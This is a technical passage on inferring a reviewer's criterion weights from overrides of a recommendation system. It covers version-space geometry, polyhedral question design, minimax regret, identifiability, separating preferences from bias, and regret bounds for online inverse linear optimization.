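This number comes from cutting a cone at its centroid, which lies n/(n+1) of the way from the tip to the base. A cut there, parallel to the base, separates off a copy of the cone scaled by n/(n+1) in every direction, so the copy has (n/(n+1))^n of the original volume. Grünbaum's proof shows that no cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves a smaller fraction of the volume. The proof replaces the body with one that has circular symmetry and compares the result with a cone.

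In the plane the smaller piece has at least 4/9 of the area. As n grows the fraction falls, but it never goes below 1/e, or about 0.368. One cut through the centroid therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, about 63.2%, however many criteria there are. An override usually does better, because it cuts past the centroid and removes it unless the two options tied. If V0 is the starting volume and Vk is the volume after k overrides, each of a recommendation based on the current centroid, then

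Vk ≤ (1 − 1/e)^k V0 ≈ 0.632^k V0.

Ten overrides leave at most 1.02% of the volume, and eleven leave at most 0.64%. With three criteria, the version space is two-dimensional, so each override leaves at most 5/9 of the area, and eight leave less than 1%. In the running example, the area shrank faster than this bound guarantees. The first override left 32% of the triangle, and the second left 42% of what remained.

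The theorem counts only overrides, not accepted recommendations, so a system might process hundreds of cases before it collects eleven overrides. The result also requires every override to be correct.

### Why a small volume can hide a large error

A region can have very little volume and still be long. Suppose we can infer from the record only that the weight on quality is at most 0.003. This leaves 0.6% of the triangle's area, about the most that can remain after eleven centroid cuts. Yet the strip runs from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), so the reviewer might care only about saving or only about speed. Its diameter, the greatest distance between any two points in it, is 1.41, the same as for the whole triangle.

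Volume is a poor measure of how far apart the remaining weights can be, even when the region shrinks evenly rather than into a long strip. With ten criteria, a region that keeps its shape while losing 99% of its volume is still about 60% as wide as before, because 0.6^9 is about 0.01.

In the running example, the two overrides reduced the area to 13% of its original value but the diameter only from 1.41 to 0.66. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the weight error of the centroid fell from 0.36 to 0.18 after the first override, then rose to 0.26 after the second. The second override correctly removed many weight vectors that put too much on saving, but those that remained leaned towards speed, so the centroid moved past the true weights.

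The analytic-centre method can certify its accuracy only after the cuts have been made, because the usual convergence proofs don't guarantee that the whole version space shrinks around w*. These proofs usually come from optimization, where the goal is to find any point in a target set. Boyd and colleagues, for example, prove an upper bound on the number of steps needed when the target set contains a ball of a given radius. Their proof relies on the fact that a region containing the whole ball cannot become too small. To infer a reviewer's weights, however, the analyst needs the entire version space to fit closely around w*, and a cut can pass through a small ball around w* while still leaving a long strip on one side.

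Zilberstein and colleagues accordingly offer no advance limit on the number of questions the analytic-centre method needs for a given accuracy, and they follow it with a second method that has one. What they prove for the first method is simple. If the final region has diameter at most ε, the estimate is within ε of the true weights, because both are inside the region. (Here ε is a distance between weights that sum to 1.)

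The region's diameter can be hard to measure exactly when there are many criteria, so they use the diagonal of the box around the region, which is never shorter than the diameter. After two overrides in the running example, the diagonal is 0.74. The centroid is 0.17 from the true weights on this scale, but the system can't calculate that distance without the true weights.

The analyst can get a tighter guarantee by choosing the estimate that minimises the worst-case error. That estimate is the centre of the smallest ball enclosing the region. After two overrides, this ball has a radius of 0.34, whereas the farthest corner of the region is 0.41 from the centroid.

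### The polyhedral method

If volume can shrink without the diameter shrinking, the next cut should go across the region's longest direction. This is the main idea of the polyhedral method in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004). The method designs comparison questions for market research, adapting each one to the respondent's earlier answers.

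They think a good question has four properties. Neither option is better on everything, because the answer would otherwise be obvious. Both answers are consistent with the earlier ones, and they are about equally likely. The region of weights left by either answer is roughly symmetric instead of long and thin.

The running example shows why the last property matters. After the first override, the region has a diameter of 1.06, and along its longest side weight shifts between saving and speed. Asking whether quality's weight was above or below 0.126 would halve the area, but if the answer were "below", the longest side would remain whole and the diameter would still be 1.06. The choice between C and D depended mainly on saving and speed, and it reduced the diameter to 0.66.

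To design a question, Toubia and colleagues first compute the analytic centre and an ellipsoid around it that approximates the shape of the region. They follow the ellipsoid's longest axis in both directions until it meets the boundary, which gives two very different weight vectors. For each vector, they then look for the option with the highest value among those worth no more than some limit M under the centre's weights. If both options reach the limit, they have equal value under the centre's weights, so the cutting plane passes through the centre. If both searches return the same option, they draw a new M at random.

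In simulations, the method did particularly well when respondents differed widely and answered accurately. Accuracy matters because the method permanently removes every weight vector that conflicts with an answer. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, a 2007 follow-up, acknowledges this weakness and models response errors.

Nobody had shown that the original method always converges to the true weights, even with perfect answers. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, identify two obstacles. First, the method picks the options and then accepts whatever cut they produce, so the cut need not be perpendicular to the ellipsoid's longest axis, and consecutive cuts may be nearly parallel. Second, the ellipsoid only loosely approximates the region. By Boyd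 and colleagues' bounds, the ellipsoid that is guaranteed to fit inside the region must be enlarged by a factor equal to the number of constraints before it is guaranteed to cover the region.

Wei and colleagues reverse the order. In each round they find the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the region, choose d − 1 mutually perpendicular cuts through that centre, and then construct a pair of options for each cut. Whatever the answers, the remaining region fits inside one section of the ball, like a quarter of a disc or an eighth of a sphere. The smallest ball around such a section has a radius of

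r × √(1 − 1/(d − 1)),

where r is the old radius. The radius therefore shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round, and the diameter must go to zero.

They measure distance using all the weights except the last, which the others determine. After the first override in the running example, the ball for quality and saving has its centre at (0.054, 0.625) and a radius of 0.379. One possible round asks whether quality's weight exceeds 0.054 and whether saving's exceeds 0.625. The remaining region then fits in a ball of radius 0.268. For the quality question, the system could offer two options, the first better by 0.946 on quality and worse by 0.054 on both saving and speed. The reviewer prefers the first exactly when

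0.946w1 − 0.054w2 − 0.054w3 > 0,

which is the same as w1 > 0.054 when the weights sum to 1. Multiplying all the differences by the same positive number gives a smaller contrast with the same cut.

The guarantee is modest when there are many criteria. With ten, a round of nine questions is guaranteed to reduce the radius by only about 6%. All the cuts in a round go through the same point. The first answer leaves that point on the region's edge, so later questions in the round may remove little. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the average reduction per question may be lower than with the original method, which they say converges very well in practice. In their experiment with linear preferences, the two methods performed about equally well. The new method's advantage is the proof, which applies to questions the system designs but not to a record of ordinary overrides.

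### Recommending while the weights are uncertain

A department can sometimes make a good recommendation without narrowing the region further. Simeone (2024), in *A Theory-Driven Approach to Large Language Models Alignment with Human Feedback*, tested a midpoint estimate on two-dimensional problems with eight different true weight vectors. The estimate predicted every preference in the test data correctly, even though the estimated weights were as much as 0.38 from the true ones.

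Similarly, the first override doesn't settle the reviewer's preference between the two suppliers that earlier exposed an error in the weights, at (0.6, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), because a reviewer who cared only about saving would prefer the second. After the second override, the first supplier is better under every weight vector in the version space, so the recommendation is settled even though the weight on saving could still be anything from 0.25 to 0.71.

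When the remaining weights disagree about the best option, the system needs a rule for choosing. Minimax regret, which Boutilier and colleagues advocate, selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. For two options x and x′ and a version space W, the pairwise regret of recommending x is

R(x, x′) = the largest value of w·(x′ − x) over all w in W.

A single linear program computes the pairwise regret of x against another option. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any option on the menu, and the system recommends the option whose maximum regret is lowest. Regret here means the possible shortfall in one case, not the total over all cases. An option has a maximum regret of zero exactly when it is optimal for every weight vector in W (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2009, *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*). The system can stop asking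 questions once the lowest maximum regret is small enough.

After the first override, minimax regret and the centroid give different recommendations between C and D. The largest possible loss from recommending C is 0.325, which occurs if the reviewer's weights are (0, 0.25, 0.75). For D it is 0.2, at (0, 1, 0). Minimax regret therefore recommends D, which this reviewer would also choose. The centroid recommends C because C is slightly better on average over the region. C is also the better choice in 58% of the region, but minimax regret compares only the largest possible losses. If all the remaining weights were equally likely, its recommendation would be wrong for most reviewers.

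Critics consider the rule too cautious for this reason. A Bayesian would assign probabilities to the remaining weights and maximise expected value. Boutilier and colleagues reply that reasonable probabilities are often hard to obtain, while bounds on the weights are easier to get and to compute with. They also argue that good average performance does little for someone who receives a bad recommendation. They report that procurement clients want a guaranteed limit on the money they might "leave on the table", even if a large loss is unlikely.

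Another objection is that adding an option can change the choice between two others. Suppose we add a supplier E that scores perfectly on saving, zero on speed and very low on quality.

| Supplier | Scores | Maximum regret without E | Maximum regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| E | (0.1, 1.0, 0.0) | not on the menu | 0.400 |

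The rule now recommends C instead of D, although nothing about either supplier has changed and the rule does not choose E. A reviewer could reasonably find this arbitrary.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate approach in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*. They study investment decisions in which the investor's attitude to risk is uncertain, treat the analytic centre as the best guess, and let the analyst adjust how much to protect against the alternatives around it.

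Minimax regret also affects what the system can learn. If the system had recommended D, the reviewer would have accepted, and an acceptance is weak evidence. Recommending C, the best option under the centroid, exposed the reviewer to a shortfall of 0.03, or at least the trouble of an override, but the correction removed 58% of the remaining weights. Grünbaum's guarantee also does not apply to minimax recommendations, because the recommended option need not be the best one under the centroid. For example, if a reviewer overrode D in favour of C, the centroid would remain in the version space.

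## Checking which weights the record can identify

A version space may be wide because the reviewer has made few overrides, in which case more will narrow it. It may also be wide because the menus never test some trade-offs, in which case more overrides from similar menus will not narrow it.

If two weight vectors predict the same choice on every menu, no method can tell them apart. Weights are identifiable when an unlimited record would leave only one candidate. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines identifiability similarly, as whether an infinite and exhaustive set of preferences contains enough information to recover a reward function that leads to equivalent behaviour. Identifiability therefore depends on the menus and on how the reviewer chooses, not on the record's length. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 has already removed the simplest ambiguity,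 their overall scale.

### Trade-offs that the menus never test

Choices depend on the weights w only through w·δ, where δ is the difference between two options on the same menu. Suppose some direction u satisfies u·δ = 0 for every such difference. Then (w + u)·δ = w·δ, so w and w + u predict the same choices. The record can identify all d weights only if the differences span all d dimensions, so that no such u exists.

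Suppose every supplier delivers in five days, so speed never varies. The system starts with equal weights, and the reviewer overrides it, giving up 0.4 of quality to gain 0.3 of saving, which implies w2 ≥ 1.33w1. The system moves to the centroid of the remaining weights. The reviewer then overrides it again, giving up 0.1 of saving to gain 0.3 of quality, which implies w2 ≤ 3w1. Saving therefore matters between 1.33 and 3 times as much as quality, and the true ratio is 2.5. More overrides can narrow these bounds, but the weight on speed could still be almost anything from 0 to 1. The version space is a wedge with its point at (0, 0, 1), and more overrides can make it thinner but can't make it shorter than 1.26.

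An inaccurate weight on delivery speed does no harm to recommendations until a supplier offers faster delivery. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, note that nobody can accurately infer components of the weights that never affect the best choice. They give this as a reason to judge a method by its regret, but low regret does not help a department that needs the weights themselves.

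A gap is harder to spot when the scoring scheme divides 100 points among the three criteria for each supplier. Every supplier then has the same total, so each δ sums to zero, and adding the same amount to every weight doesn't change the predicted choices. For example, subtracting 0.2 from each of the true weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives (0, 0.75, 0.25), which predicts the same choices even though quality has zero weight.

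Correlated criteria cause a milder version of the problem. Expensive suppliers may be both better and faster, so that quality and speed rise and fall together. If suppliers always differ by the same amount in quality as in speed, the record can identify the combined weight of the two but not how it divides between them. If the two differences are slightly unequal, the division is identifiable in principle, but the cutting planes are nearly parallel and the version space is long. For example, if each trade gives up about 0.5 of saving for 0.5 each of quality and speed, and the speed difference departs from the quality difference by at most 0.05, the range left for speed's weight can be 20 times the range left for saving's. Locating speed's weight to within 0.1 then requires cuts that pass within about 0.005 of the true weight on saving.

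### Why error-free choices still leave a region

A finite number of choices does not narrow the version space to a single point, even when the menus are varied. Each error-free choice shows only which side of a boundary w* is on. Unless w* lies exactly on one of these boundaries, every weight vector close enough to it is on the same side of each one and fits the record equally well.

A menu with a smoothly curved range of options is an exception, as Oki and Sakaue point out. Suppose the reviewer could choose any supplier whose squared scores sum to 1. This reviewer's best choice would have scores of (0.32, 0.81, 0.49), which are in the same proportions as the true weights, so a single optimal choice would reveal them all. Real menus list separate options, and each is the best for a range of weights.

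Coarse scores leave a range of possible weights even if the record is unlimited. If each criterion can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, there are finitely many possible score differences, and so finitely many cuts through the possible weights. Even if the reviewer compared every possible pair without error, and the analyst set aside the ties, the weight on saving could still be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.57.

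Economists have studied this problem in models of yes-or-no choices. To identify the weights exactly, they usually assume that at least one criterion varies continuously. Komarova (2013), in *Binary choice models with discrete regressors*, drops that assumption and derives the tightest possible bounds on each weight. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, show that some classical estimators can return a set that is too large even with unlimited data, because they don't use all the information in the choices. An analyst can also predict choices directly, without resolving the weights. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (2026) does this with two linear programs, and applies minimax regret where the permitted weights give different predictions.

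### Testing a record

In practice, we can check how well the record identifies each weight by computing that weight's range over the version space. The table shows the ranges that would remain for the purchasing reviewer's weights with an unlimited, error-free record, under different kinds of menu.

| Menus | Quality (true 0.2) | Saving (true 0.5) | Speed (true 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria vary freely | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
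| Speed never varies | 0 to 0.29 | 0 to 0.71 | 0 to 1 |
| Quality and speed always differ equally | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Scores have a fixed total | 0 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.25 to 0.33 |

When speed never varies, the ranges for all three weights are wide, even though the record determines the ratio of saving to quality exactly. The analyst should therefore also compute the range of any ratio or comparison that matters to the department.

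To find out whether more overrides would help, the analyst can treat the current estimate as true, fill in the answer to every pair of options on every logged menu, and compute the ranges again. Any width that remains is due to the menus. A quicker check uses the matrix Σ, the average of δδᵀ over all those pairs. If an eigenvalue of Σ is near zero, the menus barely test the direction of its eigenvector. If speed never varies, that eigenvector is (0, 0, 1). If quality and speed always differ by the same amount between options, it is proportional to (1, 0, −1), which shifts weight from one to the other.

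### What random comparisons reveal, with and without noise

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) consider a learner who sees randomly drawn comparisons and tries either to predict the answers to new comparisons from the same source or to estimate the weights. Without noise, the number of comparisons needed for prediction grows roughly in proportion to the number of criteria and to the inverse of the tolerated error rate. But in general, no polynomial number of comparisons is enough to estimate the weights.

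In their counterexample, one option in every pair is better on all criteria. Since no weight is negative, every reviewer gives the same answers, so even an infinite sample does not narrow the version space. The learner still predicts perfectly, because it only has to predict comparisons of this kind.

This counterexample is a worst case. If differences in every direction occur with some probability, random comparisons will eventually rule out any given wrong weight vector. The counterexample also can't produce overrides, because a system with positive weights would recommend the better option and the reviewer would accept it. Repetitive or correlated menus are a more likely problem in an override record. Ge and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears when the system can choose the comparisons.

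The ambiguity about the weights can also disappear when the reviewer makes random errors of a known form. Suppose the reviewer's choices follow the logistic formula used earlier for clinicians, with β fixed at 10, and one option in a pair is better by 0.1 on quality, 0.2 on saving and 0.1 on speed. An error-free reviewer picks that option whatever the weights are, so the choice reveals nothing about them. Under the true weights, w*·δ is 0.15, so the noisy reviewer picks it 82% of the time. An analyst who knows the formula can infer from the 82% that w·δ = 0.15. Because the weights sum to 1, 0.1 + 0.1w2 = 0.15, so the weight on saving must be 0.5.

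An error-free choice gives only the sign of w·δ, and so an inequality on the weights. The frequency of errors also gives the size of w·δ, because under the formula errors become rarer as the difference in value grows, so each frequency gives an equation.

Ge and colleagues state the general result, which extends earlier work by Zhu and others. With n comparisons and a suitable known form of noise, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is at most proportional to

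√((d + log(1/p)) / (nλ)),

where p is the permitted chance of failure and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If λ is halved, the bound requires twice as many comparisons. If speed never varies, λ is zero and there is no bound at all, so noise cannot make up for a trade-off that the menus never test.

The method depends heavily on the noise model. If β were really 10 but the analyst assumed 12, they would infer a weight on saving of 0.25 from the same 82%. With comparisons in enough different directions, the analyst can estimate β along with the weights, but only if the logistic form is right and β is the same throughout. The method also needs a lot of data. After 100 answers to the question above, the standard error of the weight on saving is about 0.26, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,700 answers. A person who sees the same question again will probably remember it and repeat the previous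 answer, so the errors would not be independent.

Noise can also make prediction harder. Ge and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed to predict the reviewer's true preferences can grow exponentially with the inverse of the error rate, because the reviewer answers near-ties almost at random. Prediction remains efficient if the options are well spread out.

### When the weighted sum is wrong

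We have assumed so far that the reviewer's preferences follow a weighted sum of the recorded criteria. If they do not, the version space may be narrow and still exclude the reviewer's actual preferences, or none of the weights in it may mean what the analyst thinks they mean.

An omitted criterion can go unnoticed if it varies with a recorded one. Suppose a reviewer has weights of 0.2 on quality, 0.4 on saving, 0.2 on speed and 0.2 on reliability, but the system doesn't score reliability. If differences in speed between suppliers have always come with equal differences in reliability, weights of 0.2 on quality, 0.4 on saving and 0.4 on speed will fit every choice. The error appears only when a fast but unreliable supplier enters the market. An omitted criterion that varies independently is easier to detect, because it eventually leads to choices that no weights on the recorded criteria can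 explain.

Vetoes distort the estimates more abruptly. Suppose the purchasing reviewer refuses any supplier whose quality is below 0.4. The system recommends (0.35, 0.9, 0.5), and the reviewer chooses (0.45, 0.5, 0.5). If the analyst treats this override as a trade-off, it implies that 0.1 of quality is worth at least 0.4 of saving, which limits the weight on saving to at most 0.2 when it is really 0.5. On a later menu, both suppliers have 0.3 more quality, so the veto doesn't apply, and the reviewer makes the opposite choice on the same trade-off, preferring the supplier with more saving. No weights satisfy both constraints by a positive margin, and the linear program that tests for this returns t = 0. The analyst can treat the veto like an institutional rule and remove the forbidden options, or add a yes-or-no criterion for meeting the minimum.

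A person may also have conflicting priorities. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people who care about a decision rule as a whole as well as about single decisions. In one example, a rule allocates two goods between two people, one of whom is a relative of the person being asked. She mainly wants an equal split but slightly prefers her family. When she considers one good in isolation, an equal split requires giving it to whoever does not get the other good. If she doesn't know who that will be, the two possibilities cancel out, and her answers reflect only her slight preference for her family. A learner who assumes that cases are separate then infers a rule that gives both goods to her relative. In such cases, no number of single comparisons can identify the weight on equality.

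The cancellation depends on her considering equally every way the rule might treat the other good. A purchasing reviewer who wants to spread contracts among suppliers, by contrast, knows who won the previous ones, so the preference shows up as overrides of suppliers that have won often. The analyst can then add each supplier's share of recent contracts as a criterion, provided the record keeps the cases in order.

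A person's priorities can also conflict within a single case, leaving them with no settled answer. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in interviews where 20 people each made three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of them showed indecision at least once. Flanigan and Si then simulated people who weighed five criteria and, when undecided, flipped a coin, followed their most important criterion, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The learner treated these answers the same as considered ones.

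| How an undecided person answers | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important criterion | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chooses the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Losses are expressed as shares of the available range of value. Recommendations were good on average, although the error in the weights was between 14% and 24% of its maximum and some mistakes were serious. These results come from simulations, and the size of the losses depends on how often people are undecided and what they do when they are.

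Monotonicity alone, the assumption that a higher score never makes an option worse, is in general too weak to replace the weighted sum as a response to these problems. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this with a task in which two people each find every option either acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0). A procedure must find, with probability at least two thirds, an option that exactly maximises the sum of the two values over all non-negative score profiles of length 1. In the worst case, the communication required grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

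With 20 criteria, there are 184,756 profiles that score equally on ten criteria and zero on the rest. None is at least as good as another on every criterion, so knowing that a person accepts one doesn't reveal whether they accept any other. The number of such profiles grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Because a comparison with three possible answers conveys at most 1.6 bits, the number of questions must grow exponentially too.

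The bound does not cover finding a nearly optimal option, or learning preferences that have some structure without being a weighted sum. It gives a reason to assume some structure, but no evidence that the weighted sum is the right one. Some evidence for the weighted sum comes from the heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, who gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations. None of the resulting predictors was more accurate than the linear model.

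### Separating preferences from bias

Even if only one weight vector explains every choice, it might not describe what the reviewer values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases). They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

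Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation favours contrived ones like these over the correct one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. A program that generates a sensible account of someone's wants and biases can also generate that person's behaviour. A few more lines turn it into a program for a person who wants nothing and simply behaves that way, so this absurd account is never much longer than the sensible one. Nor is an account in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it. They conjecture that the sensible account is considerably longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe many biases in detail, but they offer only qualitative arguments for this.

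The method in the preceding sections excludes the absurd cases by assumption. It requires non-negative weights, which rules out a reviewer with reversed preferences, and it treats overrides as attempts to pick a better option, which rules out an indifferent reviewer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot establish them.

A more realistic ambiguity is between what a reviewer values and how strongly they react to each criterion. Choices that fit weights of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for quality, saving and speed might come from a reviewer with those preferences, or from one who values all three equally but overreacts to saving, perhaps because the screen lists it first. If the second reviewer multiplies quality by 0.6, saving by 1.5 and speed by 0.9, they make the same choice as the first from every menu. No record of overrides can separate the two explanations,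 and they call for different recommendations if the department wants to serve the reviewer's considered preferences.

The strongest reply is that modest assumptions, together with evidence from outside the disputed choices, can separate mistakes from preferences. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, note that standard economics also relies on assumptions that choices cannot test. They propose assuming just enough about preferences for bets to reveal a person's beliefs, comparing those beliefs with objective probabilities, and then building a general theory of any mistakes found.

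Their main example is a fair coin that has just landed heads six times. A person can bet on heads, which pays a dollar with probability 0.55 if the next flip is heads, or on tails, which pays a dollar with probability 0.45 if it is tails. The person bets on tails. It is more plausible that they like money equally either way and wrongly believe tails is due than that they enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads. An analyst who knows about this mistake can infer preferences from other choices. If the person chooses to receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads after a run of heads, and the reverse after a run of tails, they evidently prefer blueberries.

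The same approach works for a purchasing reviewer. The department can ask the reviewer to bet on delivery times and compare the bets with what happens. To test for overreaction to saving, it can randomise the order in which the screen lists the criteria. If the estimated weights change with the order, part of the estimate reflects the display. Calling this a bias requires the assumption that a criterion's importance doesn't depend on its position on a screen, but few people would dispute that. The test would not detect a bias that is the same under every display.

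People can also judge their own choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which principles of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries and let them reconsider any choices that broke those principles. Many revised their choices to fit. Armstrong and Mindermann had already objected to this kind of evidence because people's views of their own values and rationality vary with details as trivial as question order. Revisions are therefore stronger evidence if they persist when the questions are asked differently.

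Another approach is to estimate a bias from tasks where the goal is already known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, 2019) simulated biased agents moving around a grid and trained a neural network to imitate how they plan, using tasks with known rewards. Learning the bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the loss from the network's own inaccuracy was much larger than this gain. Better networks might reduce that loss. A department could use purchases where the reviewer is told only to minimise cost, and see how the reviewer's choices depart from that instruction. This works only if the reviewer has the same biases in ordinary purchases, and Shah and colleagues warn that people may use different shortcuts in different tasks.

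A bias of known form can be useful, for the same reason that known noise can. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steers away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so their path does not reveal which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

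## Learning from overrides as they arrive

The methods described so far start from a finished record of the reviewer's decisions. A system in use has to make a recommendation for every case, including the first, and it learns only from what the reviewer does next. Its early mistakes cause losses, and theorists have worked out how large the total loss can become.

Researchers call the problem online inverse linear optimization, or contextual recommendation, the name that Gollapudi and colleagues use. Each case has four steps:

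1. A menu appears.
2. The system recommends an option x̂.
3. The reviewer chooses an option x.
4. The system incurs the shortfall w*·(x − x̂) but never learns its size.

The standard version assumes that the reviewer always picks the best option on the menu, but it makes no assumptions about the menus, which may come from an adversary who has seen every earlier recommendation. A guarantee therefore still holds if the market changes, or if someone designs the menus to expose the system's errors. The goal is to limit the regret over T cases. Theorists usually state such limits up to a constant factor, so a regret "of order √T" could be 2√T or 50√T.

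The theory also requires both weights and criteria vectors to lie in the unit ball (radius 1). Non-negative weights that sum to 1 already do, but a vector of d scores between 0 and 1 can be as long as √d. Subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves the differences between options unchanged, and dividing the results by √d/2 then brings every option into the ball. A regret of 1 on this new scale equals √d/2 on the original scale, or about 0.87 with three criteria.

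### Turning recommendation into a search for a point

Gollapudi and colleagues reduce the problem to a geometric game. A point w* is hidden in the ball. In each round the system names a point ŵ, and an opponent who has seen it replies with a direction v of length 1, subject only to (w* − ŵ)·v ≥ 0. The system then loses

r = (w* − ŵ)·v,

which is the distance from w* to the cutting plane through ŵ. A system that plays this game well can also recommend well:

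1. It takes the point ŵ as its weights and recommends x̂, the best option on the menu under ŵ. If ŵ is zero, it uses any fixed non-zero weights.
2. If the reviewer accepts, the shortfall is zero and the system skips the round. Otherwise it computes δ = x − x̂ and gives the game the direction v = δ/|δ|, where |δ| is the length of δ.
3. This reply is legal. As shown earlier, a correct override has w*·δ ≥ 0 and ŵ·δ ≤ 0, so (w* − ŵ)·δ ≥ 0.
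4. Because ŵ·δ ≤ 0, the shortfall w*·δ is at most (w* − ŵ)·δ, which equals |δ|r. Two points in the unit ball are at most 2 apart, so the shortfall is at most 2r.

Adding up the cases shows that the regret is at most twice the total loss in the game. When the reviewer replaced supplier A with B, for example, the shortfall was 0.04 and |δ|r was 0.107. The difference of 0.067 is the margin by which the system's equal weights had favoured A.

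As before, the reviewer's choice need not be the best on the menu, which matters later for reviewers who settle for an improvement.

Standard guarantees for cutting-plane methods bound the number of queries until some cut passes close to the hidden point. Later cuts may again be far from it, so these guarantees don't bound the loss in this game. The opponent must also be free to reply after seeing ŵ, because the direction of an override depends on what the system recommended.

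### From √T to d log T

The simplest learning rule adds δ to the weights after every override. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, call it the preference perceptron, and their proof is short. The weights start at zero. An override changes their squared length to

|ŵ + δ|² = |ŵ|² + 2ŵ·δ + |δ|² ≤ |ŵ|² + 4,

because ŵ·δ ≤ 0 and |δ| ≤ 2. After K overrides, ŵ therefore has length at most 2√K. Each override also adds its shortfall, w*·δ, to w*·ŵ, so w*·ŵ equals the regret. Since w* has length at most 1, w*·ŵ is no larger than the length of ŵ. The regret is therefore at most 2√K, and so at most 2√T.

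Under this guarantee, the average shortfall per case goes to zero, but the total may grow forever. If a department updates the weights only once every k cases, the limit on the shortfall is √k times as large.

Gupta and colleagues trace the later improvements. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the online version of inverse optimization in 2017 and also obtained order √T, using gradient descent and a related method. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel then replaced √T with d⁴ log T. Their rule uses the circumcentre, roughly the centre of the smallest round region containing all remaining candidates. A logarithm grows much more slowly than a square root, but with ten criteria d⁴ is 10,000, so, ignoring constants, d⁴ log T becomes smaller than √T only after tens of billions of cases.

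Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this to d log T by modifying the centroid rule. A version space with little volume can still be long, which allows large losses, so they add every point within 1/T of it and recommend with the centroid of the expanded region.

If the version space is at least 50d/T wide in the direction of the override, the thickened volume falls by at least 10%. That volume is never less than the volume of a ball of radius 1/T, so there are at most O(d log T) such overrides. Each adds at most 2 to the loss in the game. The other overrides add at most 50d/T each, or 50d in total. The rule requires knowing T in advance.

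Gollapudi and colleagues also found the first limit for arbitrary menus that does not grow with T. They recommended with the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside the version space, and applied the volume argument at every scale (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) instead of only at 1/T. The limit is of order d^(2d+2), which is 10²² for ten criteria. The same argument covers the ordinary centroid. They left open whether either rule really performs that badly.

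### From d log T to √d

Three papers in August and September 2026 brought the finite limit down to a practical size. In August, Dewasurendra lowered it to order d with a rule that combines tests into a vote on the options. The number of tests grows roughly like T^d. Theorists call the rule improper because the vote does not produce a weight vector. A proper rule fixes ŵ before the menu appears and recommends the best option under it, so a department that wants to know the weights needs a proper rule.

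Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, achieved order d with a proper rule that needs only about d² arithmetic operations per case, plus finding the best option on the menu. They build on a method by Sakaue, Tsuchiya, Bao and Oki that keeps a matrix H, called a metric, to record which directions the overrides have already tested. H starts as the identity matrix. After an override in direction v, the system makes the updates

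s = √(v·H⁻¹v),  H ← H + (τ/s)vvᵀ,  ŵ ← ŵ + ηH⁻¹v,

where τ and η are constants of order 1/d. The second update stretches the metric along v. Later steps in that direction are then shorter, while steps in untested directions stay long.

Dividing by s removes the logarithm. With a single weight, H is a number and s² = 1/H. Without the division, H grows in proportion to the number of overrides, so s² falls like 1/t and its sum grows like log T. Dividing by s makes s² fall like 1/t², which keeps the sum finite. The regret is at most a multiple of that sum plus a constant, which gives a limit of 6√3 d in the game and about 20.8d for recommendations.

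Later that month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) gave an improper method whose expected regret is at most 2²¹√d. The method compares options in pairs at several levels of precision, then draws its recommendation at random, with probabilities chosen to balance those comparisons. The number of optimizations per case can grow like (dT)^d.

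In October, Gupta and colleagues gave a proper rule that uses no randomness, runs in polynomial time, and has regret of at most 12.75√d.

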